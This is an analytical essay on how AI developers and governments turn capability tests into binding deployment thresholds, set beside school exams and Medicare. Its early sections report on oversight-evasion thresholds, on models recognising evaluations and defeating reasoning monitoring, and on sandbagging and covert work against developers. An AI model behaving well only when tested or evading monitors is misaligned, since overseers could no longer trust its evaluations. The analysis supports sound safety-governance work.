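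The announcement changed OpenAI's practice before it changed the text. OpenAI now monitors models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol model whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluation. Automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An attempt to undermine safeguards can therefore now stop a training run, but the pause is triggered by a model's behaviour, so this does not make a capability test binding.

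In September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be classified that way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards had to cover both unauthorised actions by the model and misuse by attackers, during development and after release. This is close to the reading of the framework that the Midas Project defended in February, but applied at a higher threshold.

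Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further work. This is the closest OpenAI has come to a binding threshold for something related to sandbagging, but it is still a guideline and covers training, not deployment.

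OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to study these abilities. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes agreements that the company signed in November with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. It is less clear who does the work inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that the Financial Times reported the Preparedness team's disbandment in July, which OpenAI disputes.

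The latest proposal would partly bypass the categories. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on shared capability limits and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds one. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it does not measure specific capabilities such as hacking or work with viruses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

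### Google's change from version 3.0 to version 3.1

Google's framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google set these levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, but included the misalignment levels "for illustration only". Google wanted to detect when a model's reasoning became good enough that it might undermine human control, but it attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. A model could have reached one of the misalignment levels without the framework specifying what had to happen next, so in practice Google was still only measuring these capabilities.

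In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google introduced a weaker kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not severe. Google has set two of these levels so far. A model reaches the first if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack that causes significant harm. The second concerns *stealth*, the ability to get around basic oversight, and *situational awareness*, the ability to discover and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running. A model reaches this level if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

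Google therefore stopped calling the misalignment threshold "critical" and attached requirements to it. When a model reaches the threshold, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. Before an external release or a high-risk internal use, Google must judge the risk acceptable. It can either show that safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, have reduced the risk enough, or conclude that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google can continue developing the model without doing either.

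The two tracked levels set different burdens of proof. A model reaches the weapons level only if someone finds that it provides material help. It reaches the stealth level if Google cannot rule out a danger, so a poor or inconclusive test counts against the model. This is a cautious way to introduce a threshold whose tests are still new.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes tests of whether a model can work out facts about its deployment and apply them, and whether it can reason about oversight and get around it. A model needs both abilities to scheme, which means to secretly pursue a goal the developer did not intend. A model that fails the tests therefore very likely can't scheme successfully in deployment, and the paper argues that this was true of the Gemini models of the time.

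Once a model passes the tests, Google can no longer use that argument and has to rely on its safeguards or on evidence that the model has no tendency to scheme. Evidence about tendencies is weaker, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that the October 2026 model recognises evaluations much more often, and that it can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

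### What only critical levels require

Google says that it applies its process to tracked levels "proportionately". In practice, it leaves out several steps.

| | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Significant | Severe |
| Early-warning tests | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold | Not required | Yes |
| Assessment of remaining risk | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | Not required | Yes |
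| Recommended security level | None stated | From 2+ to 4 |

A *safety case* is a structured, assessable argument that the developer has reduced a risk to an appropriate level. The security levels describe how well Google protects a model's weights against theft, on a scale that broadly follows one from the research organisation RAND. Google recommends level 2+ for the misuse thresholds and level 4 for a model that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities. It also aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

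Leaving out the safety case saves work on a lesser risk. The lack of an alert threshold is harder to justify for stealth, because a model that has passed the level might already recognise tests well enough to distort the results by the time an assessment is due. Google can limit this danger by testing often, and its framework provides for lighter checks on new versions of a model.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the critical and tracked levels separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is useful because readers told only that a model is below the critical level might not realize that it has passed the tracked one.

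### Two meanings of "tracked"

OpenAI uses "Tracked" for the strongest status a category can have, while Google uses it for the weaker of two kinds of threshold. Because the same kind of risk can have both thresholds at Google, comparing the two companies' lists by name would be misleading.

| Ability | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tracked Category | Critical level |
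| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Tracked and critical levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Tracked and critical levels |
| Speeding up AI research | Tracked Category | Critical levels |
| Evading oversight | Research Category | Tracked level |
| Manipulating people | Not in the framework | Critical level, labelled exploratory |

The last two rows show the largest differences. A Google model that can evade oversight needs a separate risk decision before release, whatever its other abilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, an OpenAI model with the same ability needs one only if it is also dangerous in a Tracked Category. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but a model that reaches it still needs a safety case. This suggests that a company can make a threshold binding while admitting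 that the science behind it is immature, which makes OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion look weaker.

### How specific the promotion rules are

OpenAI's five criteria are more specific than Google DeepMind's rules, but they leave out much of what a promotion decision needs. The framework sets no minimum interval between reviews and no deadline for a decision, and it does not require OpenAI to explain why a category stays in research. The measurability criterion also depends partly on OpenAI's own effort, since a company that spends little on developing a test can truthfully say it has none. OpenAI promises to invest in such tests but does not say how much or by when.

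The criteria also apply only to categories, and neither framework specifies how a new test within a binding category starts to affect deployment decisions. OpenAI's framework does not require a trial period, a limit on faulty tasks or a check that repeated runs agree before OpenAI gives an automated test a pre-set warning score. If OpenAI adopted the invented cyber benchmark, the framework would allow it to set such a score at once or to run the test for years without one.

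Google has not published criteria for creating a tracked level or turning one into a critical level. It says it may add tracked levels as its threat modelling develops, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. Even so, Google attached consequences to its misalignment threshold within seven months, while OpenAI has not yet promoted a capability under its written criteria.

Both companies give reasons for keeping this discretion. Google argues that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. It also says it can't always predict which safeguards will suit future models, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk to balance safety with innovation. OpenAI wants to weigh all available evidence, including how robust each test's method is. It also asks its Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are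 as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

These are good reasons not to let a single score decide, but weaker reasons for leaving the timing open, because a company can commit to a date before the science is mature. OpenAI could report every six months which of the five criteria each Research Category still fails and what evidence would change that assessment. Google could say what finding would lead it to add a critical level for stealth and name the person responsible for deciding.

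## Government benchmarks without mandatory consequences

OpenAI and Google decide for themselves when a capability should affect deployment. Governments have also begun to create tests and require testing, at first with weak consequences or none. In June 2026 the US president ordered a secret benchmark of cyber-attack skill, but developers whose models score highly have no legal duty to act. The European Union made risk assessment compulsory in August 2025, but its regulator could not fine developers until August 2026.

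### What the US order contains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

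A developer can then take three voluntary steps. It can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies, give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, which may come before the public launch, the date many news reports use. If the invented company planned two weeks of partner testing before selling its model, the government could have the model 44 days before the public.

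The order says that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This restriction applies only to the powers that Section 3 creates. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including the power to control exports.

Designation also has an advantage for developers, because the order directs CISA to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A high score therefore identifies a model as a hazard and also as a product the government wants defenders to have.

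### What officials had finished by August

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it, and did not mention in the statement whether the benchmark was ready.

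The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that a covered model must be closed (the developer does not release the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves little time to fix any problems found in the review.

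If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best model available, the score needed to qualify rises as models improve. Suppose a model that scores 65% on the benchmark is dangerous enough to deserve review this year. Once the best models score 85%, a new model that scores 65% may no longer count as state-of-the-art, although it could do just as much damage.

Excluding open-weight models, which anyone can download, is also awkward because a developer can't recall a model after people have copied it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review would probably never have reached those anyway. Some American companies that work with open weights don't know whether they may submit a model, and they fear that customers will prefer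 closed products that look government-approved.

Little is known about how the programme has run since. Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he named no participating company. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. No designation of a covered frontier model appears to have become public by early December, though the NSA could have made one in secret.

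### Whether a voluntary review works as a gate

The clearest case of a delayed release predates the framework. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

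OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its own tests had put the model below the Critical cyber threshold. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the flagship version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model. It also objected to government control of access as a long-term default, arguing that such control keeps the best tools from the people defending computer systems.

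OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reports that the government gave OpenAI a "green light" after more testing and meetings, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected that description and said no permission "is required or granted". Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after the exchange with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

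OpenAI's wider release was on hold while the government tested the model, much as it would have been under a formal gate, but no public rule specified what score would cause a delay or what OpenAI had to do to end it. The Next Web argues that the finished framework has the same defect, because companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge a review based on secret benchmarks and thresholds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

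A government request is hard to refuse when the government has stronger powers in reserve. In the same month, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take both models offline (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI described its own preview as voluntary, but it had just seen a government order force a competitor's models offline.

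The government's first step in easing the restrictions on Anthropic suggests that it was not reacting to capability alone. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, about 200 firms. Officials restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations while Fable 5, the version meant for the general public, stayed restricted, according to Fortune (2026). The more dangerous version came back first because fewer people could use it. A benchmark score doesn't reflect that difference in access, since it measures only what a model can do. Export controls were also a crude tool. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 before the administration lifted the restrictions, Defense One reports.

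These cases suggest that a voluntary review can delay a closed American model whose developer wants to stay on good terms with Washington. They are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer refused. The order also does not provide for an extension if testers find something alarming on day 29. Thirty days would be enough for the automated and manual testing in UK AISI's pilot arrangement, but probably not for a controlled trial with human participants as well. If officials needed longer, they would have to ask for more time or turn to export controls.

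Volunteering may also slow a developer's own work. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this limit to cover the developer's own staff. A company that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments could lose much of that help for a month, which gives it a reason to submit the model late or not at all.

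### The agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, when CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was pressing Meta to join.

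The agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release, but its testers can suggest safety improvements. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* predicted that the reviews would shape how and when new models reach the public, and this happened with GPT-5.6 within two months.

CAISI could also pressure developers by publishing its results, but it lost much of that influence in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new order. The dispute inside the White House was partly about who should review the most powerful models. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put the work under a civilian-led framework, argues that people can see and question a civilian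 agency's decisions more easily than those of the security services.

The government has also limited testing by its allies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies in September not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the practice has not been uniform. If the policy holds, it removes a useful check, because two institutes testing the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes before release.

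A third voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. None of these four commitments is a capability threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

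The accord gained deadlines in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor with enough access could check how a company built its baselines and thresholds, but the reported milestones do not require it to.

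### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. If the tasks leaked, developers could train on them, and the scores would overstate their models' ability. A developer that wanted to avoid review could instead train its model to fail them. A published threshold of 62% would also tempt companies to aim for 61%. And a realistic test may contain unknown software flaws or NSA techniques that would help an attacker.

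These reasons for secrecy are strongest for the tasks, weaker for the threshold and weakest for the baseline. The NSA could reveal that it had compared models with, say, 30 professional hackers without revealing what it had asked them to do. It could also publish the margin of error, how well repeated runs agree and the date of each change to the threshold. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a covered model performs like an elite government team or an average security consultant.

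They also can't see whether the threshold has moved. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that classified thresholds give the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Suppose the NSA raised the threshold from 62% to 70% just before a company submitted a model that scored 65%. The change might correct a faulty baseline, or it might be a favour to the company. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but developers have an interest in the result, and researchers who see classified material can't discuss it freely.

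The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework, which sets out the procedure and is not classified. The government could publish it without releasing any test tasks. The White House official's only explanation was that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right signed the letter, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

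Secrecy also affects competition, because companies that have seen the framework can plan a launch around a 30-day review, while smaller developers don't know whether their models qualify or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that allied governments don't know whether they can be partners.

### Duties before penalties in the European Union

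*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which relies on public criteria. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a small model may be very good at hacking. But a developer can calculate the amount before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it.

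Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

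| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the rules | Secret threshold on a cyber benchmark | Public criteria, mainly computing used in training |
| Who decides | Director of the NSA | European Commission |
| Developer's duty | None | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No fixed review period |
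| Penalties | None | Fines, restriction or withdrawal, since August 2026 |

During the year between the two European dates, the duties were already law, but companies could practise their assessments before they risked a fine. The year resembles a measurement period in that respect, although it tried out the companies' procedures rather than a particular test, and no benchmark score became binding when it ended.

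Because the date was fixed, developers knew from the start when enforcement would begin, and none could postpone it by being slow to build a test. This was a clear advantage over the promotion rules at OpenAI and Google. But enforcement began for every risk at once, including those that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

### Assessing manipulation with an immature method

Harmful manipulation is the clearest example. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyber-attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.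 For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release a model.

OpenAI covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 but says that methods for assessing this risk are at an early stage. A hypothetical experiment shows why a threshold is hard to set. Suppose 500 people read a political argument written by a model and 500 others read one written by a professional campaigner. On a 100-point scale of opinion, the model's readers move by 8 points on average and the campaigner's by 5. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95% margin of error is then 3.1 points, so the model's 3-point advantage could be due to chance.

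Testing 5,000 people in each group would reduce the margin to 1 point, but the company still wouldn't know what the result meant. Being more persuasive than a campaigner is not harmful in itself, since the argument may be true. The experiment also measures the effect of one message read once, while the worry is about millions of people talking to a model for months. Researchers can't ethically run a realistic trial of election manipulation, so they have little to check a laboratory score against.

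The European legal duty to assess the risk still has some value without a good test. Unlike the measurability criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it requires companies to try anyway, and the Commission can compare their attempts. The Commission can object if a developer runs no study or a careless one. It would find it much harder to prove that a particular score should have stopped a release, because no accepted threshold exists.

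Monitoring after deployment, which OpenAI prefers for this risk, can supply some of the missing evidence. If investigators find an influence campaign that used a model, they can check whether the model's earlier test scores indicated the risk. But this evidence comes only after people have been exposed to the campaign, and undetected campaigns provide none.

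## How schools, hospitals and bank supervisors phase in new tests

Developers and governments have phased in AI tests for only a few years. Schools, hospitals and bank supervisors have phased in tests for much longer, and their records also show how people respond once a test has consequences. The useful questions about each are who wanted an accurate baseline, whether the consequences came when promised, and how behaviour changed when they did.

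### A trial year for American exams

In spring 2014, more than four million American schoolchildren sat trial versions of new maths and English exams. The results did not count, and students and schools received no scores. Two groups of states, PARCC and Smarter Balanced, had written the exams to match the Common Core, a shared set of standards for what children should learn. The test-makers wanted to find faulty questions, check that school computers could run the exams and learn how hard each question was. Smarter Balanced used the trial data to help set its pass marks that November, and the first official exams followed in spring 2015.

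The exams became official within a year, but the consequences for teachers took longer. Many states had agreed to judge teachers partly by their students' scores. In 2013 the federal Education Department let states put off personnel decisions based on the new exams until the 2016–17 school year. In August 2014 it also let them leave the first year's results out of teachers' evaluations.

New York introduced its own Common Core exams in 2013, and the share of students rated proficient in English fell from 55% to 31% in a year, partly because the state had raised the standard. By 2015 about a fifth of students were refusing to sit the exams. That December the state stopped using the results in teachers' evaluations for four years, and in 2019 it made the change permanent by dropping the requirement to use them.

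The states and test-makers needed an accurate baseline, because a badly placed pass mark would have caused trouble for years. Teachers had less reason to want one, because many teacher evaluations measured how much students improved, and a low first score would have made later progress look better.

### What students lose by not trying

A trial exam also gives students little reason to work hard. Wise and DeMars (2005), in *Low Examinee Effort in Low-Stakes Assessment*, reviewed 12 studies and found that motivated students scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on average than less motivated ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical motivated student scores higher than about 72% of the less motivated group.

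A gap of that size can make a threshold based on trial scores too low. Suppose the median score in a trial is 50, with a standard deviation of 15, and an exam board sets the pass mark at 50 because it wants half of students to pass. If low effort in the trial lowered everyone's score by 0.59 standard deviations, or about 9 points, the median on the official exam will be about 59 and about 72% of students will pass. The board may mistake the effect of greater effort for an improvement in teaching.

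*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) separated effort from knowledge by paying students for their test results. Just before a 25-question maths test, some students received $25 and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong. They had no time to study, so any gain had to come from trying harder. American students did better when paid, but scores in Shanghai hardly changed, probably because students there were already doing their best. The researchers estimated that the same extra effort across the United States would have moved the country from 36th to 19th in the 2012 international maths rankings.

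The difference between the two countries means an exam board can't correct trial scores by adding a fixed number of points. AI tests have the same problem, because some developers put far more work into elicitation than others.

### The sawtooth effect

When an established exam changes, scores usually drop, climb for a few years and then level off until the next change. Researchers call this the sawtooth effect because of its shape on a graph. It most likely occurs because teachers need time to learn what earns marks on a new exam, and students at first have few past papers to practise on.

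Ofqual, England's exam regulator, measured the effect in *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016). Students take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Ofqual studied grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade, for more than 1,100 A-level and AS-level units and 450 GCSE units after reforms in 2010 and 2011. Exam boards move these boundaries to keep the share of students with each grade roughly steady, so a rising boundary suggests students are earning higher marks.

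On average, the boundaries rose fairly fast for three years and then more slowly. Ofqual estimated that if the boards had not raised them, the share of students reaching a given grade would have grown by about 2 percentage points a year in the first three years and by 0.5 points a year after that. However, the boundary for an E, the lowest A-level pass, kept rising at a steady rate.

Grade boundaries can move for other reasons, so Ofqual also asked examiners in four subjects to rank sets of three scripts by quality. Most rankings broadly matched the changes in the boundaries. Ofqual concluded that students and teachers need about three years to get used to a new exam, and that later gains are more likely to reflect real learning.

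### Score inflation

Some of the rise in scores during a test's early years is inflation, meaning that scores rise faster than the knowledge they are supposed to represent. Ofqual repeats an example from the American researcher Daniel Koretz, in which an exam tests a student's vocabulary with a small sample of words. If the teacher knows which words are likely to come up and drills them, the score can rise steeply while the student's vocabulary barely grows.

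Researchers can detect score inflation by comparing results on the new test with results on another that nobody is preparing for. In a 1998 study of Kentucky's exams, Koretz and Sheila Barron found that average reading scores rose over the first two years of a new state test but did not rise on an established national one. Other researchers later found much the same elsewhere.

Teachers can raise scores in several ways, some of them legitimate. They can spend more time on the topics an exam covers, drop those it leaves out, or coach students in the format of the questions. They use these methods mainly when schools face sanctions for poor results, so a trial without stakes can't show how much scores will inflate later. Kentucky's check remains useful after an AI benchmark starts to affect deployment decisions. If models improve on the tasks developers know about but not on a private set,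 the developers have probably trained for the test.

### How England adjusts its grades

If exam boards ignored the sawtooth effect, students who sit a reformed exam in its first year would get worse grades than the students just before or after them. England prevents this with an approach called comparable outcomes. Exam boards use a year group's earlier results, such as national tests at age 11 for students taking GCSEs, to predict what share of the group should earn each grade. They then set the grade boundaries to come close to that prediction.

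Suppose 20% of students earn an A in the first year of a new exam, with the boundary at 70 marks. Two years later, the students taking the exam had equally good results at age 11, but they know the exam better and 24% of them score 70 or more. The board raises the boundary to perhaps 72, so that about 20% still earn an A. Examiners can argue for a different result if the scripts justify it, though they rarely do.

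The approach also stops standards from slipping. Examiners choosing between two boundaries tend to pick the lower one, and they start from that choice the following year. Ofqual notes that the share of A grades at A level rose year after year between 1996 and 2009, although international tests showed no meaningful improvement.

Wonkhe's *Attainment, assessment and the sawtooth effect* objects that the adjustment makes a student's grade depend partly on how everyone else did, so the grade becomes more like a place in a ranking than a measure of what the student knows.

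Grade boundaries set on little early data can also cause a crisis. In 2012 the boundaries for GCSE English were much tougher in June than in January, which affected thousands of students. Ofqual said examiners had been too generous in January, when few students had taken the new units, and refused to regrade the June papers. According to SecEd's *Legal action threatened in GCSE grading row*, headteachers threatened to sue, and the education minister declined to interfere. The High Court rejected the legal challenge in 2013. Ofqual kept its standard, but students' grades depended on which month they had sat the exam.

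Comparable outcomes would be a dangerous way to set an AI threshold. The method works for school exams because each year group is much like the last, so the exam board can attribute an unexplained jump in marks to familiarity with the test and cancel it out. The invented company's models rose from 31% to 47% on the cyber benchmark in six months, and most of that rise may be a real gain in capability. A regulator who raised the threshold to keep the share of "dangerous" models constant would also cancel out real gains, which the test is meant to detect.

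### Medicare's path from reporting to payment

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, took eight years to move from paying hospitals for reporting their results to paying them for good results. *Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2011), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the history and the rules.

| Date | What happened |
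|---|---|
| Financial year 2005 | Hospitals that didn't report on 10 quality measures got an annual payment increase 0.4 percentage points smaller |
| Financial year 2007 | The reduction for not reporting grew to 2 points |
| November 2007 | CMS sent Congress a plan for paying by results |
| July 2009 to March 2010 | Baseline period for the first 13 measures |
| May 2011 | CMS published the final rules and thresholds |
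| July 2011 to March 2012 | First period in which results counted |
| October 2012 | Payments began to depend on those results |

At first, hospitals lost money under the scheme only if they failed to report their results. A hospital could report terrible results and still receive the full payment increase. CMS therefore got data from nearly every hospital before any of them had a financial reason to make the results look better.

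The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) must publish a measure on a public website for at least a year before the start of any performance period used to set hospital payments. CMS posted a set of measures of hospital-acquired conditions, such as falls and pressure ulcers, on 3 March 2011 and planned to start their performance period on 3 March 2012, although it later suspended that plan. One commenter asked for two years of publication. CMS refused, saying that a year was enough for hospitals and patients to become familiar with a measure and that a longer wait would delay important measures.

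The year is a minimum, so on its own it would have let CMS wait indefinitely. Congress prevented that by fixing the date of the first payments, and the consequences took effect on time, unlike those of New York's exams. When hospitals asked CMS to begin the first performance period in April 2013, it replied that the law required payments to start in October 2012.

CMS also wanted to add measures as soon as their year was up, without the usual public rule-making. It dropped this idea after hospitals and others objected, because they wanted formal notice and a chance to comment. Keeping the rule-making process meant that measures were added more slowly, but hospitals and others could still challenge them.

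### What CMS learned before results counted

The years of reporting improved the scoring as well as the data. CMS had planned to score a survey of patients' experience by percentiles because a few small hospitals scored far above the rest in its first analysis, which covered about 500 hospitals. By 2011 it had results from more than 3,000 hospitals and the distortion had gone, so CMS switched to the simpler method it was using for other measures.

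CMS had proposed measuring death rates over 18 months so that each hospital would have more cases. Hospitals pointed out that death rates vary by season and that 18 months would count some seasons twice. CMS compared the reliability of 12, 18 and 24 months of data, found that 12 was enough, and changed the rule. An AI company could use its measurement period to find out how many runs or tasks it needs before setting the number.

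### One hospital's score

For most measures, CMS uses results from the baseline period to set an *achievement threshold*, which is the median hospital's result, and a *benchmark*, which is the average result of the best tenth of hospitals. A hospital can then earn points for doing well compared with other hospitals or for improving on its own past results, and only the higher of the two scores counts.

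A hospital between the threshold and the benchmark earns achievement points by the formula

9 × (result − threshold) / (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5

and one that has improved but is still below the benchmark earns improvement points by the formula

10 × (result − own baseline) / (benchmark − own baseline) − 0.5

with both rounded to the nearest whole number. A hospital at or above the benchmark gets 10 points, and one below the threshold gets no achievement points.

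CMS gives the example of "Hospital I", measured on the share of suitable heart-attack patients who receive a clot-dissolving drug within 30 minutes of arrival. The threshold was 65.48% and the benchmark was 91.91%. Hospital I treated 42.97% of these patients in time during the baseline period and 81.63% during the performance period.

| | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 9 × (81.63 − 65.48) / (91.91 − 65.48) + 0.5 = 6.0 | 6 |
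| Improvement | 10 × (81.63 − 42.97) / (91.91 − 42.97) − 0.5 = 7.4 | 7 |

Hospital I therefore gets 7 points. CMS combines the points from all measures into a total score, which determines how much the hospital receives from a shared pool. In the first year CMS filled the pool by withholding 1% of hospitals' basic payments. The share has since risen to 2%, according to MHA's *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026). A hospital with $100 million in such payments now contributes $2 million and may get back more or less.

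Medicare still uses the median and the top tenth. For the 2026 financial year, the threshold on the measure of severe sepsis treatment is 59.7% and the benchmark is 84.4%, according to Quality Reporting Center's *FY 2026 Hospital VBP Quick Reference Guide* (2025). But for spending per patient, Medicare calculates both numbers from data for the period being scored. That keeps the standard up to date, but a hospital can't know its target until the period is over.

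### Whether a hospital could lower its own baseline

A low starting score makes improvement points easier to earn. One commenter warned CMS that excellent hospitals might perform badly for a while so that they could later be paid for recovering. CMS answered that a hospital can earn up to 10 points for achievement but only up to 9 for improvement, so a top hospital does better by keeping its score high.

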